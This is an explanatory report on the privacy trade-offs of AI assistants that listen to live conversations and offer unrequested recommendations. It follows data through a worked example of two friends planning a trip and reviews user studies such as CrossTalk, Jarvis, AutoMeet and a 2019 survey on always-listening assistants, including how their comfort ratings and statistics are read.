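# Privacy trade-offs of AI assistants that listen to live conversations and make recommendations

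## How an assistant turns live conversation into recommendations

An always-listening assistant is software that processes nearby speech continuously or for long periods, without waiting for a command. It may run on a phone, a laptop, glasses or a wristband. It can turn people's conversations into summaries, reminders, search results and draft emails, and it offers some of these without being asked, which is called making a proactive recommendation. Older voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri mostly wait for a request. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025), a survey of the field, calls the newer programs "overhearing agents" because they use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to work from talk between people.

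These assistants help users without being asked, but to do so they process what users and their companions say. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends a lot on what data each step creates and who ends up with it.

### From speech to suggestion

Suppose two friends, Dana and Luis, are having coffee and planning a weekend walking trip, with an assistant running on Dana's phone. Dana suggests leaving early on Saturday and sharing the drive. Luis says he can't drive because he had a seizure in August and his doctor wants him to wait until spring. They settle on Saturday anyway.

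The microphone picks up both speakers' voices, including their tone and pauses, along with some nearby conversation. Zhu and Callison-Burch count pauses and hesitations as useful signals because they may mean that a speaker is unsure and could use help. Depending on the maker, the audio may stay on the phone for a few seconds or travel to a company's servers. Amazon (2026) says in a product announcement that its Bee wearable processes audio in real time and then deletes it.

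Most earlier systems used speech recognition to turn the audio into a transcript before passing anything to a language model, because until recently few models could take in sound directly. Hedy, an app that offers suggestions during conversations, transcribes on the user's device by default, according to its *Privacy Policy*, but if the user connects a cloud transcription service, the speech goes to that service instead. Deleting the audio does not delete the transcript, which anyone who holds it can search for a word such as "seizure". Bee keeps no audio, but its plan comparison lists conversation transcripts as a feature of the paid plan.

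Many systems also label each line of the transcript by speaker, a step called diarization. Telling two speakers apart is easier than identifying one of them as Luis, which requires either a name in the conversation or a stored model of his voice. Apple builds such a model from five short phrases that the device's owner reads aloud when setting up Siri, and keeps it on the device. In this conversation, a labeling mistake would attribute Luis's illness to Dana.

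A language model then has to infer the topic and what Dana might want. Zhu and Callison-Burch consider this harder than an ordinary chatbot's job, because nobody has told the model either one and it can't ask. It might infer that Dana needs to get two people to the start of the walk with one driver, or by train. It might also infer that Luis has epilepsy, though he never said so and a single seizure can have other causes. In the design that Zhu and Callison-Burch favor, the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses what to do, and the user never sees that text. The phone's owner could keep the text if the model runs on the phone, and the platform (the company behind the assistant) could keep it if the model runs in the cloud.

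To look something up, an assistant needs a search query, and a raw conversation makes a poor one because it is long and mostly irrelevant. Meng, Tonolini and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained a language model to condense a conversation into a short query, which improved search results. They had no record of what the people talking would have typed, so they created training queries from documents that people had linked to in online discussions. Another model generated questions each document could answer, and they kept the question that best fitted both the document and the discussion. In one thread about pancakes, for example, somebody recommends a Staffordshire oatcake. "What is a Staffordshire oatcake?" fits the document well enough, but they kept a question about recipes for savory oatcakes because it also fits the discussion.

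For Dana, the assistant might search for "trains to the trailhead Saturday morning" or "weekend trips for someone who can't drive after a seizure". The second query follows the conversation more closely, but it also reveals Luis's illness to the company that runs the search engine. A filter that rewards closeness to the conversation could well favor the second query, although Meng and colleagues were measuring the quality of the results rather than privacy.

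Some tasks change Dana's own records, which spreads the data further than searching does. Amazon says that when a wearer mentions needing to send an email or schedule a meeting, Bee can draft the email or create the invitation. If Dana's assistant writes "train, Luis can't drive" into a shared calendar, the calendar company has a copy and so does everyone with access. Alexa also passes some requests to "skills", which are apps that other companies write. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, those companies may get the text of a request but never the voice recording. With Alexa+, the newest version, they may also get relevant information from earlier interactions. Amazon's example is a music app that receives what the user said before about snorkeling gear and beaches so that it can build a better vacation playlist.

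The suggestion now has to reach Dana while she is busy talking. *ChatMuse* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality prototype for small groups talking in person, limits the text to 50 words in bullet points. Zhu and Callison-Burch want suggestions that a person can check at a glance and dismiss without effort. A card on Dana's phone reading "Luis can't drive: trains from 7:40" would meet that standard, but it would also show the reason to anybody looking over her shoulder. The app or the platform could also log whether she taps the card or swipes it away.

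After the conversation, the assistant keeps a summary, perhaps a to-do item, and perhaps a memory entry such as "Luis, no driving until spring." It can write that entry without showing anything to anyone. Memory helps it make better guesses next time, but also lets it build up conclusions that no single conversation contained. Amazon says that Bee identifies trends in the wearer's mood and changes in their relationships over weeks. It also says that no one else, including Amazon, can access the customer's transcripts and summaries unless the customer chooses to share them.

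### Four kinds of system

Few products run this whole sequence, and they differ most in what sets it going.

**Wake-word assistants** keep the microphone on all the time but record a request only after the device detects a phrase such as "Hey Siri" or "Alexa". In Apple's account of Siri, a small detector on the device checks a short stretch of recent audio, which new audio keeps overwriting, and discards whatever lacks the phrase. If the detector finds a likely match, a larger model checks it again. On personal devices such as iPhones, another model compares the voice with the owner's, and a last stage checks the whole utterance for signs that the speaker was not addressing Siri. Apple gives "seriously" and "cereal" as examples of words that sound similar to "Siri".

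Alexa works in a similar way, except that the second check happens in Amazon's cloud, so a false match on the device (such as "Alex") sends some speech to Amazon before the check stops it. The request itself also goes to the cloud. Some owners could keep that processing on the speaker until Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025, as The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) reported. The wake word is also becoming less of a boundary, because joining Alexa+ turns on a mode, on compatible devices, that lets people make follow-up requests without repeating it.

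People turn on **meeting notetakers** for a particular meeting. In Google Meet, a video-call service, the feature is called "Take notes for me". According to Google, it begins when a host or participant starts it and does not cover what people said earlier. Meet notifies everyone in the call and shows a pencil icon on their screens. The notes list decisions and next steps, including who is responsible for each step. *Plaud made earbuds for people who want to record every meeting* (Bonifacic, 2026) covers the Plaud One, a hardware notetaker that became public in August 2026.

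**Assistants that make suggestions during a conversation** have to be quick, since a train time is no use to someone who has already booked a hire car. Hedy is a commercial product, but most others are research prototypes, such as ChatMuse and CrossTalk, a 2023 system for video calls. These assistants are still unfamiliar to most people. In the user study in *ProAgent* (2025), 90% of participants had never used a proactive assistant of any kind.

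**All-day wearables** run for as long as the wearer leaves them on. Amazon's Bee Frontier, announced in October 2026, goes on the wrist or clips to clothing and lasts up to a week on one charge. The Bee Eclipse sticks to the back of a phone and lasts three weeks. Both have a button that turns processing on and off and a light that shows when it is on. Apple's newest watches can also take notes through the day, using a feature called Siri Recap.

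An assistant can move from one category to another as its features change. In September 2025, Zhu and Callison-Burch listed Bee among products that review the day's transcripts in the evening and suggest to-dos. Within months, Bee was drafting emails and invitations from what the wearer had said.

### Why unrequested help takes so much listening

When Dana says "Alexa, when is the first train on Saturday?", she has already done the hard part by noticing a need, picking the moment and putting the need into words. The software only has to process those words. Without such a request, the software must find the moment on its own in talk that is mostly about other things. There is no way to know in advance which sentence will matter. Luis's remark about driving, for example, becomes relevant only because of what Dana said about the car.

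In a hypothetical but plausible case, a person who makes twenty ten-second requests a day sends a little over three minutes of speech for processing. A wearable that is on for twelve hours a day takes in up to twelve hours of audio, including silences, which is about two hundred times as much. An assistant that looks for chances to help also has to process speech more deeply than a wake-word detector, which matches a sound pattern and can discard everything else without interpreting it. The assistant has to interpret the conversation to determine whether help is needed, even though nearly all of it calls for none.

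Deciding whether to step in with a recommendation is difficult even with good material. *ProCIS* (Samarinas and Zamani, 2024) presents a test built from 2.8 million Reddit conversations, in which software reads a thread and decides whether to offer a Wikipedia article. The researchers first assumed that an article was relevant if someone in the thread had linked to it, but crowd workers found that only 63% of the linked articles gave useful context. Reddit threads are also public and typed, unlike most live conversations. The paper mentions the possibility of a bot listening in a meeting room, but a footnote puts privacy questions outside its scope.

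An assistant needs more context when it tries to help early. Meng and colleagues distinguish explaining something a speaker has just mentioned from anticipating what the speaker will want next. In a thread about pancakes, for example, anticipation means bringing up the oatcake after somebody says that savory pancakes are nice but before anyone has named one. The software can base that suggestion only on the earlier conversation.

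Developers have ways to limit interruptions. ChatMuse's model flags whether each possible suggestion would add anything, and the headset shows only those that pass. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) trains and scores the decision to speak together with the content of the hint, on the grounds that a good hint at the wrong moment is useless. *ProAgent* found from participants' feedback that the presence of a relevant object or setting isn't enough to justify a suggestion, because the user may have no interest in it. These methods reduce what the user sees but not what the microphone picks up, since the software needs the speech to decide whether to stay quiet.

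Limiting when the assistant listens also limits how much it can help. It could run only in certain places or during meetings in the calendar, but it would then miss the conversation in the café. Or Dana could press a button when she wants something. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite an earlier study in which a user-initiated assistant activated one-fifth as often as an always-active one. They point out that people can't always tell when help would be available, and that pressing a button after the interesting sentence is too late unless the device has kept the most recent audio. A short buffer that the device keeps overwriting would still hold much less than a day's transcript.

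### Who has a stake

Dana turned on the assistant and gets the train times. She can read, correct and delete the summary. Luis is what researchers call a bystander, a person whose speech an assistant captures although he did not choose to use it. He benefits a little because he is going on the trip too, but the most sensitive fact in the conversation is about him, and the assistant's settings are on Dana's phone.

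The platform has a commercial reason to make the assistant useful, and it may have other uses for what people say. If a customer connects Bee to Amazon.com, the store's homepage will recommend products based on things mentioned in conversation. The customer decides whether to connect the two, even when someone else mentioned the item. Amazon also uses people's interactions with Alexa to train its models, and human reviewers check what it describes as an extremely small sample. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* describes research by Umar Iqbal of Washington University in St. Louis on how Amazon infers people's interests from their use of smart speakers and targets advertising at them. That research concerned commands, and a day of ordinary talk would reveal far more about a person's interests than a list of songs and timers.

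App developers want context from the conversation because it improves their recommendations. For example, a travel app that knows a user has had a seizure can leave out car rentals. Developers store the data they receive on their own systems, so deleting a request from Alexa does not delete what a skill's developer has kept.

Employers become involved mainly through the notetakers. In Google's business service, an administrator turns the feature on for the staff. According to Google, the notes go to the meeting's organizer and whoever started them, and they follow the organization's retention rules for Meet data. A company has good reasons to record who agreed to do what, but people also chat at the start of meetings. If Luis had told a colleague then why he was coming in by train, the reason could have ended up in notes sent to his manager.

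## What people say when asked whether they are comfortable

In *CrossTalk*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 13 people who had just tried a prototype whether they were comfortable with software interpreting what they said so that it could make suggestions, and 12 said yes. This may be weaker support for assistants like Dana's than it seems, because people can mean several things when they say they are comfortable, and some of those meanings are very different from agreeing to be recorded.

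### Comfort, concern and agreement

Stated comfort is how comfortable people say they are with an assistant transcribing and interpreting their speech. Concern is their worry about what might happen to the data, and intention to use is their guess about whether they would use such a product. Willingness to be recorded means agreeing to real recording, and continuing to agree, when they could refuse. A questionnaire can measure the first three, but observing willingness to be recorded requires a live microphone and a real chance to refuse.

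Suppose Luis chats about films for twenty minutes in a laboratory study and ticks "comfortable". A week later, Dana asks whether she can leave her assistant on while they talk about his seizure, and he asks her to turn it off. His answers are consistent, because the researchers only asked about software hearing his views on films. Conversely, an employee might dislike the notetaker in her weekly meeting but attend anyway because her only alternative is to miss the meeting, so her attendance is poor evidence of willingness.

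People are often open to a listening assistant and also concerned about privacy. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-based memory assistant, reports a survey of 50 people. In it, 32 said yes or maybe to an assistant that listens with consent, and 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy, so at least 28 gave both answers.

Survey questions don't separate these attitudes cleanly either. In *Is It a Concern or a Preference?* (2022), Colnago, Cranor and colleagues showed people in the United States 69 statements about privacy, 30 of them from commonly used research questionnaires, and asked how far each described an attitude, a preference, a concern, an expectation, a decision or a behavior. Participants read many of the statements meant to measure concern as describing something else, such as a preference, and no statement measured only one thing. A person who agrees that they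 are "comfortable" might therefore mean that they aren't worried, that they would choose this arrangement, or just that they can put up with it.

### The CrossTalk study

CrossTalk is a video-call program with a shared canvas for maps, documents, web pages and recordings of shared screens. It transcribes the call continuously and uses the ten most recently recognized words to search the text on the canvas and descriptions of the program's functions. The search matches meaning rather than exact words. If somebody says "we can also go to New York", CrossTalk offers to move the map there. If somebody has feedback on one part of a presentation, it marks the point in the recording where the presenter covered that part. Users can ignore these prompts, which disappear after a few seconds. They can also see a live transcript at the bottom of the window unless they minimize it.

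The researchers had hoped to study CrossTalk in ordinary use. In pilot tests, speech recognition was still too slow and made too many mistakes with natural conversation, so they ran short, controlled sessions instead. Nine men and four women aged 21 to 39 took part, all fluent in English and used to remote meetings. Eight were students and five worked in technology companies. Each received $30 for a one-hour remote session.

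After a ten-minute introduction, the experimenter spent fifteen minutes playing a classmate or colleague asking where to go in the participant's city. The two then spent another fifteen minutes acting out a company meeting about next steps, which included a PDF to discuss, a presentation by the experimenter and a short quiz. A questionnaire and an interview filled the last twenty minutes. The participants answered on a five-point scale, as follows.

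| Statement, in short | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossTalk was intuitive to understand | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| It was easy to use when it recognized my speech correctly | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| It could support communication | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| It could support collaboration | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| I understood that it made recommendations by interpreting conversation | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| I'm comfortable with it interpreting my speech to make recommendations | 6 | 6 | 1 |

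Participants responded to the statements about comfort much as they did to the others. At least 12 people agreed with each statement, and nobody disagreed with any of them. The counts alone don't show whether participants were as comfortable with the listening as they were pleased with the maps, or whether they enjoyed the session and kept agreeing. The latter is a familiar risk when every statement is positive and the person who ran the session is about to interview the participants.

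P12 was the least comfortable participant in the study and the only one who answered "neutral" on comfort. In an interview, P12 described having fun with the recommendations even when they were wrong, and could imagine using CrossTalk for tabletop games. But P12 also wanted the option to remove the data and said, "Anything that's permanent would give me some anxiety", because people don't always want to be completely on the record.

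P12 was the only participant who didn't answer "agree" or "strongly agree", so P5 must have chosen one of them. P5 thought CrossTalk would make a good trip-planning tool but wasn't sure whether there would be a privacy issue "if you're talking about a person or something controversial". P5 belongs among the 12 comfortable people, but seems to have been comfortable with little beyond the conversation that had just taken place.

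All 13 participants said they understood that the recommendations came from their conversation. They could truthfully say this without knowing that CrossTalk used a Google cloud service to pick out names and places, or how long anyone would keep the transcript.

### Explanations that the study did not test

Xia and colleagues questioned the high comfort that participants reported and suggested several possible reasons for it. Participants may have been comfortable because CrossTalk was useful, taking over tasks that are tedious with existing tools. It was also new to them, and one called it "magical". People may give up some privacy for something that has just delighted them. Participants may also have known enough about how the program used their speech to feel comfortable with it. They may have accepted from a research prototype what they would refuse from a commercial product. The casual,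 simulated conversations may also have put them at ease.

The study could not test any of these explanations, because all 13 people used the same prototype once, in the same two harmless scenarios. To test the novelty explanation, researchers would have to ask the same people again after weeks of use. To find out whether the casual talk mattered, they would need a second group whose members discussed something they would not want repeated.

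Whether the comfort lasts depends on its cause. If people were comfortable mostly because the suggestions were useful, they should stay comfortable as long as the suggestions are good. If the cause was novelty or patience with a prototype, the comfort could fade soon after people buy the finished product and start routinely recording their private lives. And if people were comfortable because they could see their words on the screen, a company might preserve that comfort by making the listening just as visible, although that is harder on a clip or a wristband.

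Xia and colleagues recommended letting users control whether CrossTalk draws on their speech, then observing how their use of its recommendations changes in a real deployment. This would measure behavior rather than stated comfort. They acknowledged that their small study with simulated meetings gave no insight into how people would receive the technology outside the lab.

### How far 12 out of 13 goes

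Even setting those doubts aside, 13 people is a small sample. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. If a share *p* of all people like the participants would agree that they are comfortable, the share who agree in a random sample of *n* people will be within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed share is within that distance.

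For 12 out of 13, or 92.3%, the interval runs from roughly 67% to 99%. The lower end is easy to check. If *p* were two-thirds, the distance would be 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333/13), or about 25.6 percentage points, and 92.3% is almost exactly that far above 66.7%. (The simpler formula in many textbooks puts the observed share under the square root instead, and here it would give an upper limit of 107%.)

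So nearly everyone in the population could be comfortable, but it's also possible that a third of people are not. Some could even be actively uncomfortable. None of the 13 disagreed with the statement, but by the same method, as many as 23% of similar people might.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the researchers picked the 13 people at random from the group they wanted to learn about. The group these participants most closely represent is students and technology workers under 40 who are used to video calls and willing to spend an hour testing a new one. Adding a thousand more people from that group would narrow the interval to a few points, but it wouldn't show what people outside it, such as retired nurses, think.

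A newer study gives some idea of how much the choice of participants can matter. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that joins a Zoom call, follows the discussion and speaks up when the group misses or misstates a fact in a document the agent has read. The researchers recruited 23 unpaid participants through announcements at their institute. Participants discussed research papers in groups of two or three with a member of the research team, who made deliberate mistakes for the agent to catch.

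Participants trusted what Jarvis told them (4.22 out of 5 on average) and found it helpful (3.91), but they were less willing to use it in their own meetings (3.52). Willingness varied with experience. It averaged 4.00, or "probably", among the 14 people who used a voice assistant at least monthly and 2.78, just below the middle of the scale, among the 9 who never used one. There was a similar gap between people who had used AI in a meeting before and those who had not. A study that recruited only regular users of voice assistants could therefore report much more willingness than one that recruited only non-users.

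Nine people is a very small group, and Oh and colleagues found that a few participants who were wary of AI in general accounted for much of the split. People who had used neither a voice assistant nor AI in meetings gave four of the five lowest ratings. It is also unclear whether using Alexa makes people more relaxed about listening software or whether relaxed people are more likely to buy an Alexa. The participants were rating their willingness to use Jarvis, which depends on privacy but also on whether they want a machine correcting them in front of colleagues. One participant found the repeated corrections "a little embarrassing".

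### Who else was talking

In CrossTalk, the only other person in each conversation was the experimenter, who knew what the software did and had chosen to use it. Nobody in the study was a bystander like Luis, and no participant had a friend's illness to keep private. Their answers are about software interpreting their own speech, and aren't evidence of how people feel about exposing someone else or being exposed by a friend.

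An older experiment came closer to a real conversation. In *Investigating Proactive Search Support in Conversations*, Andolina, Orso and colleagues (2018) asked 12 pairs of people to talk for twenty minutes about travel or films while the experimenter watched over a video link from outside the room. A search agent called SearchBot listened through microphones on the table, picked out names and topics, and showed related web pages and ideas on each person's laptop. For comparison, each pair also had a conversation in which they used an ordinary search engine instead.

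The 24 people who tried SearchBot rated only about a third of its suggested topics and 17% of its suggested web pages as relevant, but 14 of them preferred it to a search engine. Several said they could keep eye contact with their conversation partner because they didn't have to stop and type. Seven had no clear preference, and three preferred the search engine because it made them feel in control.

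The experiment can't show whether people accept being overheard in return for help. Its 12-item questionnaire covered the effect on the conversation, the quality of the experience and the relevance of the suggestions, but not privacy or recording. The loss of control that Andolina and colleagues reported was over searching, not data. Every condition also involved listening, so participants were choosing between two ways of getting information while the microphones stayed on. SearchBot kept running during the search-engine conversations, with its results hidden, so that the researchers could count how often people mentioned its topics by chance. The researchers also filmed the sessions.

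By 2026, some participants wanted the agent in some settings but not others. When Oh and colleagues asked where people would not want Jarvis, nine named formal or high-stakes settings such as interviews, presentations and large meetings, and six named private conversations with family and friends. Routine work meetings were the most popular setting for it. These preferences can be consistent, but a single average for "willingness" hides the differences between settings.

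Jarvis also shows how people's answers about using an assistant can differ from their answers about being recorded by it. Jarvis appears under its own name in the list of participants, and Oh and colleagues treat joining a meeting after that disclosure as consent, following the custom for AI notetakers. Someone who objects would have to leave the call or persuade the others to remove Jarvis. A student who objects in a supervisor's weekly meeting might do neither, and so would not be counted as refusing.

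### How the question changes the answer

The questions so far did not mention recording, but Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) asked about it in *AutoMeet*. Their prototype transcribes recorded meetings, summarizes them with a language model and lets people search the summaries with a chatbot. It makes no live suggestions. Engineers in automotive research departments could try it on real meetings before answering a survey.

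Survey respondents read that automatic minutes require a recording, which "will be deleted after processing and will not be used for any other purposes". They then rated whether they would agree to have their meetings recorded in this way, on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The 41 answers averaged 1.59, and the median was 1, so at least 21 people answered 1.

This question comes closer to measuring willingness to be recorded than a general question about comfort does, but the engineers were agreeing to a recording that came with a promise. No version of the question left out the promise, so we can't tell how many of them would have agreed without it. The promise also covered only the recording, and in the full system the researchers envisage, the minutes stay in a database that colleagues can search.

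That gap matters because some objections were about permanence. When asked for reasons against recording, four people said that it creates a permanent record of statements nobody meant to be permanent, which is close to P12's worry. Four others thought it would discourage open discussion and new ideas, and four feared deliberate misuse. The most common reason, given by 12 people, was protecting personal or confidential information.

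The engineers also rated some privacy features from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important). An easy way to start and stop recording averaged 1.76, automatic removal of personal data 1.87, and deletion of the recording 2.58. Deletion may have rated as less important because people took it for granted after the survey promised it elsewhere, or because they cared more about what got recorded.

Later in the survey, 33 of 35 people said they would use a tool like AutoMeet if the researchers dealt with concerns such as data security. This yes was also conditional, and the condition made it easier to give because each person could imagine a solution that satisfied them. Baeuerle and colleagues concluded that recording would be difficult to introduce in daily practice, and one comment they received was "I will not record my meetings".

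Reassurances and warnings in a survey can change how willing people say they are to share information. In *Indirect Content Privacy Surveys*, Braunstein, Granka and Staddon (2011) gave different versions of a survey to groups of 200 people and asked, among other things, how many of their online purchase records they would show to close friends and family. One version did not mention privacy. Another warned people about fraud and the risks of sharing, and reminded them in the question that purchase records may contain sensitive information. The share willing to show most or all of their records was 41% lower in the version with the warnings.

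Braunstein and colleagues thought that drop came mostly from the warnings making people exaggerate their concern, because the news was already full of stories about privacy. If so, the CrossTalk statement is reasonable, since it doesn't alarm anybody. But they accepted that a warning might also teach people about a risk or remind them of it, and people who have just thought about a risk are better able to say whether they accept it. The CrossTalk statement mentioned the benefit, recommendations, but no risks. It probably drew more agreement than a statement that mentioned stored transcripts would have, although nobody ran that comparison.

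A question can also leave out too much. *Measuring Privacy*, which reports studies of how context affects people's views on privacy, argues that survey questions are highly ambiguous when they don't specify the important circumstances. For a listening assistant, those would include who is speaking, what they are talking about and who receives the transcript. CrossTalk participants had to fill in these details themselves, probably from the pleasant half hour they had just spent. Dana might answer differently about using the same software in a café with Luis.

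Researchers have long argued about the "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy but hand over personal information anyway. In *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023) explored whether the opposite also happens, with people who sound dismissive about privacy still acting to protect it. For example, someone might tick "strongly agree" when asked if they are comfortable with a listening assistant, then leave their phone in another room before discussing a diagnosis.

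*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) uses an online field experiment to argue that the apparent inconsistency between what people say about privacy and what they do comes from uncertainty about risk. If that is right, people who say they are comfortable may be reporting their feelings accurately but guessing how dangerous the recording is. They could change their minds once they learn who keeps the transcript.

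## How people weigh usefulness against sensitivity

A common explanation for why people let software listen to them, called the privacy calculus, is that they expect to gain more than they lose. The idea dates from the 1970s and first concerned what people reveal offline. *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (Dinev and Hart, 2006) applied it to online shopping, using data from 369 people. Privacy concerns made people less willing to give the personal information that a purchase requires, but trust in the internet and personal interest could together outweigh the risks they saw.

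In the privacy calculus, Dana weighs the usefulness of getting train times against the chance that her conversation with Luis reaches someone who shouldn't have it. This explains her decision only if she can estimate both the benefit and the risk, she is the one who gets the benefit and bears the risk, and she is free to refuse.

### What the calculus takes for granted

Someone who asks Alexa for the first train on Saturday knows what she will get if it works. It's hard to see how she could estimate the benefit of leaving an assistant on all day, since she doesn't know whether it will offer anything useful. She does know what she tends to forget, though. In the *REMORA* survey, 46 of 50 people said they forget important points from conversations at least sometimes, and 35 said this causes them problems.

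People can also learn how good the help is by using it. After Oh and colleagues made Jarvis show the page each answer came from, participants' average trust in its answers rose from 2.48 to 4.74 out of 5. Everyone saw the version without sources first, so some of the rise may reflect growing familiarity. Still, Dana should be able to estimate the benefit much better after a month of suggestions than on the day she signs up.

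The harm to privacy is harder to estimate, and experience helps less, because Dana may never find out what happened to a transcript. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that asking people to accept a privacy notice is fundamentally flawed because it assumes they can understand every relevant fact when they choose. People may not even be weighing benefits against harms. *Of Guardians, Cynics, and Pragmatists*, a paper on how internet users protect their privacy, argues that humans normally act on feeling rather than logic.

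A defender of the calculus can answer that a rough guess is often enough, and that unease may be a rough guess about risk. Dana doesn't need to know the probability of a data breach to prefer that the assistant hear about trains rather than seizures. This answer holds if people overestimate the risk about as often as they underestimate it. But if most users don't realize that a company keeps their transcripts, they will consistently underestimate it.

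The calculus also counts only the gains and losses of the person deciding. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), an article about AI companies that report users to the authorities, points out that when a user writes about other people, the information is about them too. An assistant that listens to a live conversation also picks up what those people say themselves. If Dana considers only the harm to herself, she could reasonably approve a recording that harms Luis far more than it helps her.

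Many people consider how a listening assistant might affect their friends. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable that alerts people when they use words they are trying to avoid. One participant was uncomfortable using it around friends and family because it might process sensitive parts of their conversations. Such concern protects friends only if the user guesses correctly what they would mind.

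Finally, people may not be free to refuse, like the employee with a notetaker in her weekly meeting, or may see no point in refusing because they believe privacy is already lost. The privacy calculus can still explain the employee's agreement if it counts missing the meeting as a downside of refusing, but then her agreement no longer shows that she thought the notetaker was worth having.

### What people would trade in 2019

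In *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019) asked people to weigh usefulness against sensitivity for an imaginary always-listening assistant. They surveyed 178 adults in the United States in January 2019, before such assistants were on the market, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were 32 years old on average and better educated than the general public, and about 43% owned a smart speaker.

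Each participant heard one of 33 recordings, about two minutes long, of real people talking at home. The recordings came from collections made for linguists, so the researchers could cover a range of topics without recording participants' own lives. In one, a mother who thinks she has a sinus infection asks her son what they should get Robbie for his birthday. About a third of participants heard a conversation about health, and others heard conversations about relationships, shopping, careers, travel or food.

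Participants imagined that they were one of the speakers and that an always-listening assistant had recorded the conversation. They proposed at least three services the assistant could offer based on it. For each service, they rated how useful it would be and how comfortable they would be with the assistant using the conversation to provide it. They then chose whether to let the assistant use all, part or none of the conversation. They also rated how personal the conversation was, which Tabassum and colleagues used to measure sensitivity.

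Participants would refuse to let the assistant use the conversation for 47% of the 517 proposed services analyzed, let it use part of the conversation for 25% and let it use all of it for 28%. About 30% of participants refused every service they had proposed, 39% allowed the use of at least part of the conversation for every one, and 31% allowed some services and refused others. If everyone proposed roughly the same number of services, the people with mixed answers refused a little over half of theirs.

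People rated 77% of the services as slightly or very useful, so they must have refused at least 24% of all the services despite finding them useful. This fits the privacy calculus, since someone can find a service useful and still consider the loss of privacy too great.

Most people (69%) gave the same verdict on every service. They could have been following a rule, which would fit the calculus less well, but someone carefully weighing usefulness against sensitivity could easily have reached the same answer three times. Each person heard only one conversation, so the sensitivity of the speech stayed the same, and most of the services were useful.

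People's reasons are better evidence that some of them were not weighing usefulness against sensitivity. Three people refused every service because they didn't trust the company to respect their privacy, and four allowed full use for every service because they did. Nobody with mixed answers mentioned trust. Tabassum and colleagues concluded that trust is a precondition for using such a device, although seven people are not many to base that on.

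In their explanations, 129 participants mentioned privacy, 49 doubted that the assistant would work well enough, and 15 disliked the idea of it making decisions for them. One wrote, "I would not want flowers to be ordered without me seeing them," but wouldn't have minded advertisements from flower shops.

People also disagreed about how much the assistant should hear. Twelve chose to share the whole conversation because they thought it would make the help more accurate. Fourteen thought the device should identify the relevant parts and discard the rest, though it would have to process the whole conversation first.

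### The trouble with recommendations

Recommendations of products, places or services made up 41% of the proposals, and 113 of the 178 participants suggested at least one. General information, such as advice on diet, made up 25%, and storing and retrieving information made up 15%. No other kind of service, such as booking appointments or giving directions, exceeded 4%.

Recommendations were also the service people were least comfortable sharing speech for. They were uncomfortable 62% of the time, compared with 53% across all services. They were most comfortable letting the assistant contact somebody for them (59% of the time), but that figure represents only 10 of 17 proposals.

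Tabassum and colleagues suggest that people may hear a recommendation as an advertisement, which would be a problem for assistants whose main job is to recommend things. Newer evidence supports this suggestion. In focus groups reported in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), young people discussing voice assistants saw a link between what they said aloud and the advertisements they received, and it strengthened their sense that someone was monitoring them.

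However, the 62% figure may make recommendations look worse than they are. When Tabassum and colleagues accounted for the usefulness of the service, the topic of the conversation and some differences between participants, they found no clear difference in comfort between recommendations and general information. Some of the discomfort probably came from the conversations that prompted the recommendations, or from the people who proposed them.

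### From ratings to odds

Tabassum and colleagues used ordered logistic regression to find which factors were associated with people's decisions. This method suits outcomes with a natural order, here refusing, allowing part and allowing all. It estimates a coefficient, *b*, for each factor, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds of allowing more use when that factor rises by one point and the others stay the same. The same rise multiplies the odds themselves by *e* (about 2.718) to the power *b*, which is called the odds ratio.

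Four factors remained after the researchers dropped those that added little. Comfort, usefulness and sensitivity were each measured on a five-point scale. The last column of the table shows how a person's chance of allowing at least part of the conversation changes from a starting point of 50%.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, one point higher | 0.68 | 1.97 | 66% |
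| Usefulness, one point higher | 0.61 | 1.84 | 65% |
| Sensitivity, one point higher | −0.23 | 0.79 | 44% |
| Owning a smart speaker | 0.76 | 2.14 | 68% |

One extra point of usefulness offsets about 2.7 extra points of sensitivity (0.61 / 0.23). Improving a service from "slightly useful" to "very useful" would offset most of the shift from a "very ordinary" conversation to a "somewhat personal" one.

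It would be a mistake to conclude from this that people will share almost any conversation for slightly better suggestions, because participants were rating services they had invented themselves. They considered only 11% of these services useless, so the survey provides little evidence about how people react to the irrelevant suggestions that a real assistant makes. The conversations also belonged to strangers, so participants had nothing to lose if a sinus infection they called "very personal" became known. Sensitivity would probably matter more to them if the infection were their own.

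The exchange rate is also very imprecise. Each person rated the sensitivity of one conversation, so the estimate for sensitivity depends on comparisons between different people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to −0.01. If the estimate for usefulness is held at 0.61, one point of usefulness could offset anywhere from 1.4 to more than 40 points of sensitivity, although sensitivity ratings can differ by at most 4 points.

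The comfort result is less informative than its size suggests, because being comfortable with an assistant using a conversation is close to being willing to allow it. Smart speaker owners may also have been more relaxed about listening before they bought one, as with the regular voice-assistant users who tried Jarvis.

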